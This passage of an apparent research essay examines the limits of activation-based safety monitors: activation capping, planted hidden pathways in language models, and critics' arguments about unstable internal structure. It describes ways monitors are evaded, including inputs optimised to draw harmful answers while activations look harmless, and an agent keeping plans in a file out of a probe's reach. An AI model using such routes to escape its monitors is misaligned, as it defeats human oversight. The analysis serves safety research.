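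Unusual activations can be harmless, because later layers may ignore whatever is unusual about them. But a change that looks harmless in one context can have an effect in another. In an extended version of the example, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 before the network gives a third answer, "C", but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. A monitor that changes activations could likewise pass every test and still make some untested input more dangerous.

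Keeping each activation within its normal range does not guarantee that the combination is normal. If a network's usual activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but (1, 1) is outside the circle. Activation capping changes only one coordinate, so it could create a combination that the model never produces by itself.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can recognise these cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, but some interventions activated them. They then made 1.4 million interventions meant to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she", and checked which of the successful ones stopped working when they switched the pathways off.

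Distance from normal activations did not identify the misleading successes. On the "he" or "she" task, two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, which means the misleading cases tended to be closer to normal than the genuine ones. A better test was to hold later neurons within their normal ranges and check whether the new answer remained. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal.

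In the same models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This result is reassuring only about out-of-range neurons, because the same measure detected 80–94% of planted pathways that used them but at most 2.6% of those that used abnormal combinations.

Searching for the most effective direction increased reliance on abnormal routes through the network. On the "he" or "she" task, when a planted pathway pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of an optimised direction's successes depended on that pathway. In GPT-2, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers reduced this share to under 5%. Developers who train a correction to produce safe answers might need a similar penalty, since training rewards the answer regardless of how the network reaches it. Liu and Chen note that an abnormal route may be acceptable if the goal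 is only to control behaviour. A safety monitor is meant to control behaviour, but it also has to keep working on untested inputs.

### Whether the internal structure is stable enough

Probes, caps and ablations all attach to particular components. Some critics argue that this makes them a poor foundation for AI safety, because they assume that a model's internal structure will stay stable and that it reliably predicts behaviour. The argument has three steps:

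1. A network can produce the same behaviour through different internal arrangements. Self-repair is one example. In another, Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) optimised inputs that drew harmful answers from a model while its activations looked harmless to the monitors reading them.
2. Retraining, a new architecture or new tools can change the arrangement. If an agent starts keeping its plans in a file, a probe for planning may find less of the plan in its activations.
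3. A constraint on one component therefore does not secure the behaviour, and more capable systems will probably have more ways around it.

A network's structure may be complicated without being arbitrary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The counterweights support this view. If compensation follows a fixed rule that is partly visible in the weights, the network has not reorganised itself, and self-repair is one more part of the structure to map. Gong and colleagues' method also found useful backups in eight models other than GPT-2. When fine-tuning makes probes less accurate, new ones usually recover most of the lost accuracy.

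The reply is convincing for a fixed model on ordinary inputs. Self-repair counts against monitors that rely on a single component, but not against monitoring components in general. The reply is weaker after an update, because the developers have to map the backups and counterweights again before they can trust the monitor. It also doesn't address Bailey and colleagues' attacks, which searched for arrangements that the monitors had not learned. Even a complete map of the network would not cover a plan that the agent has written to a file.
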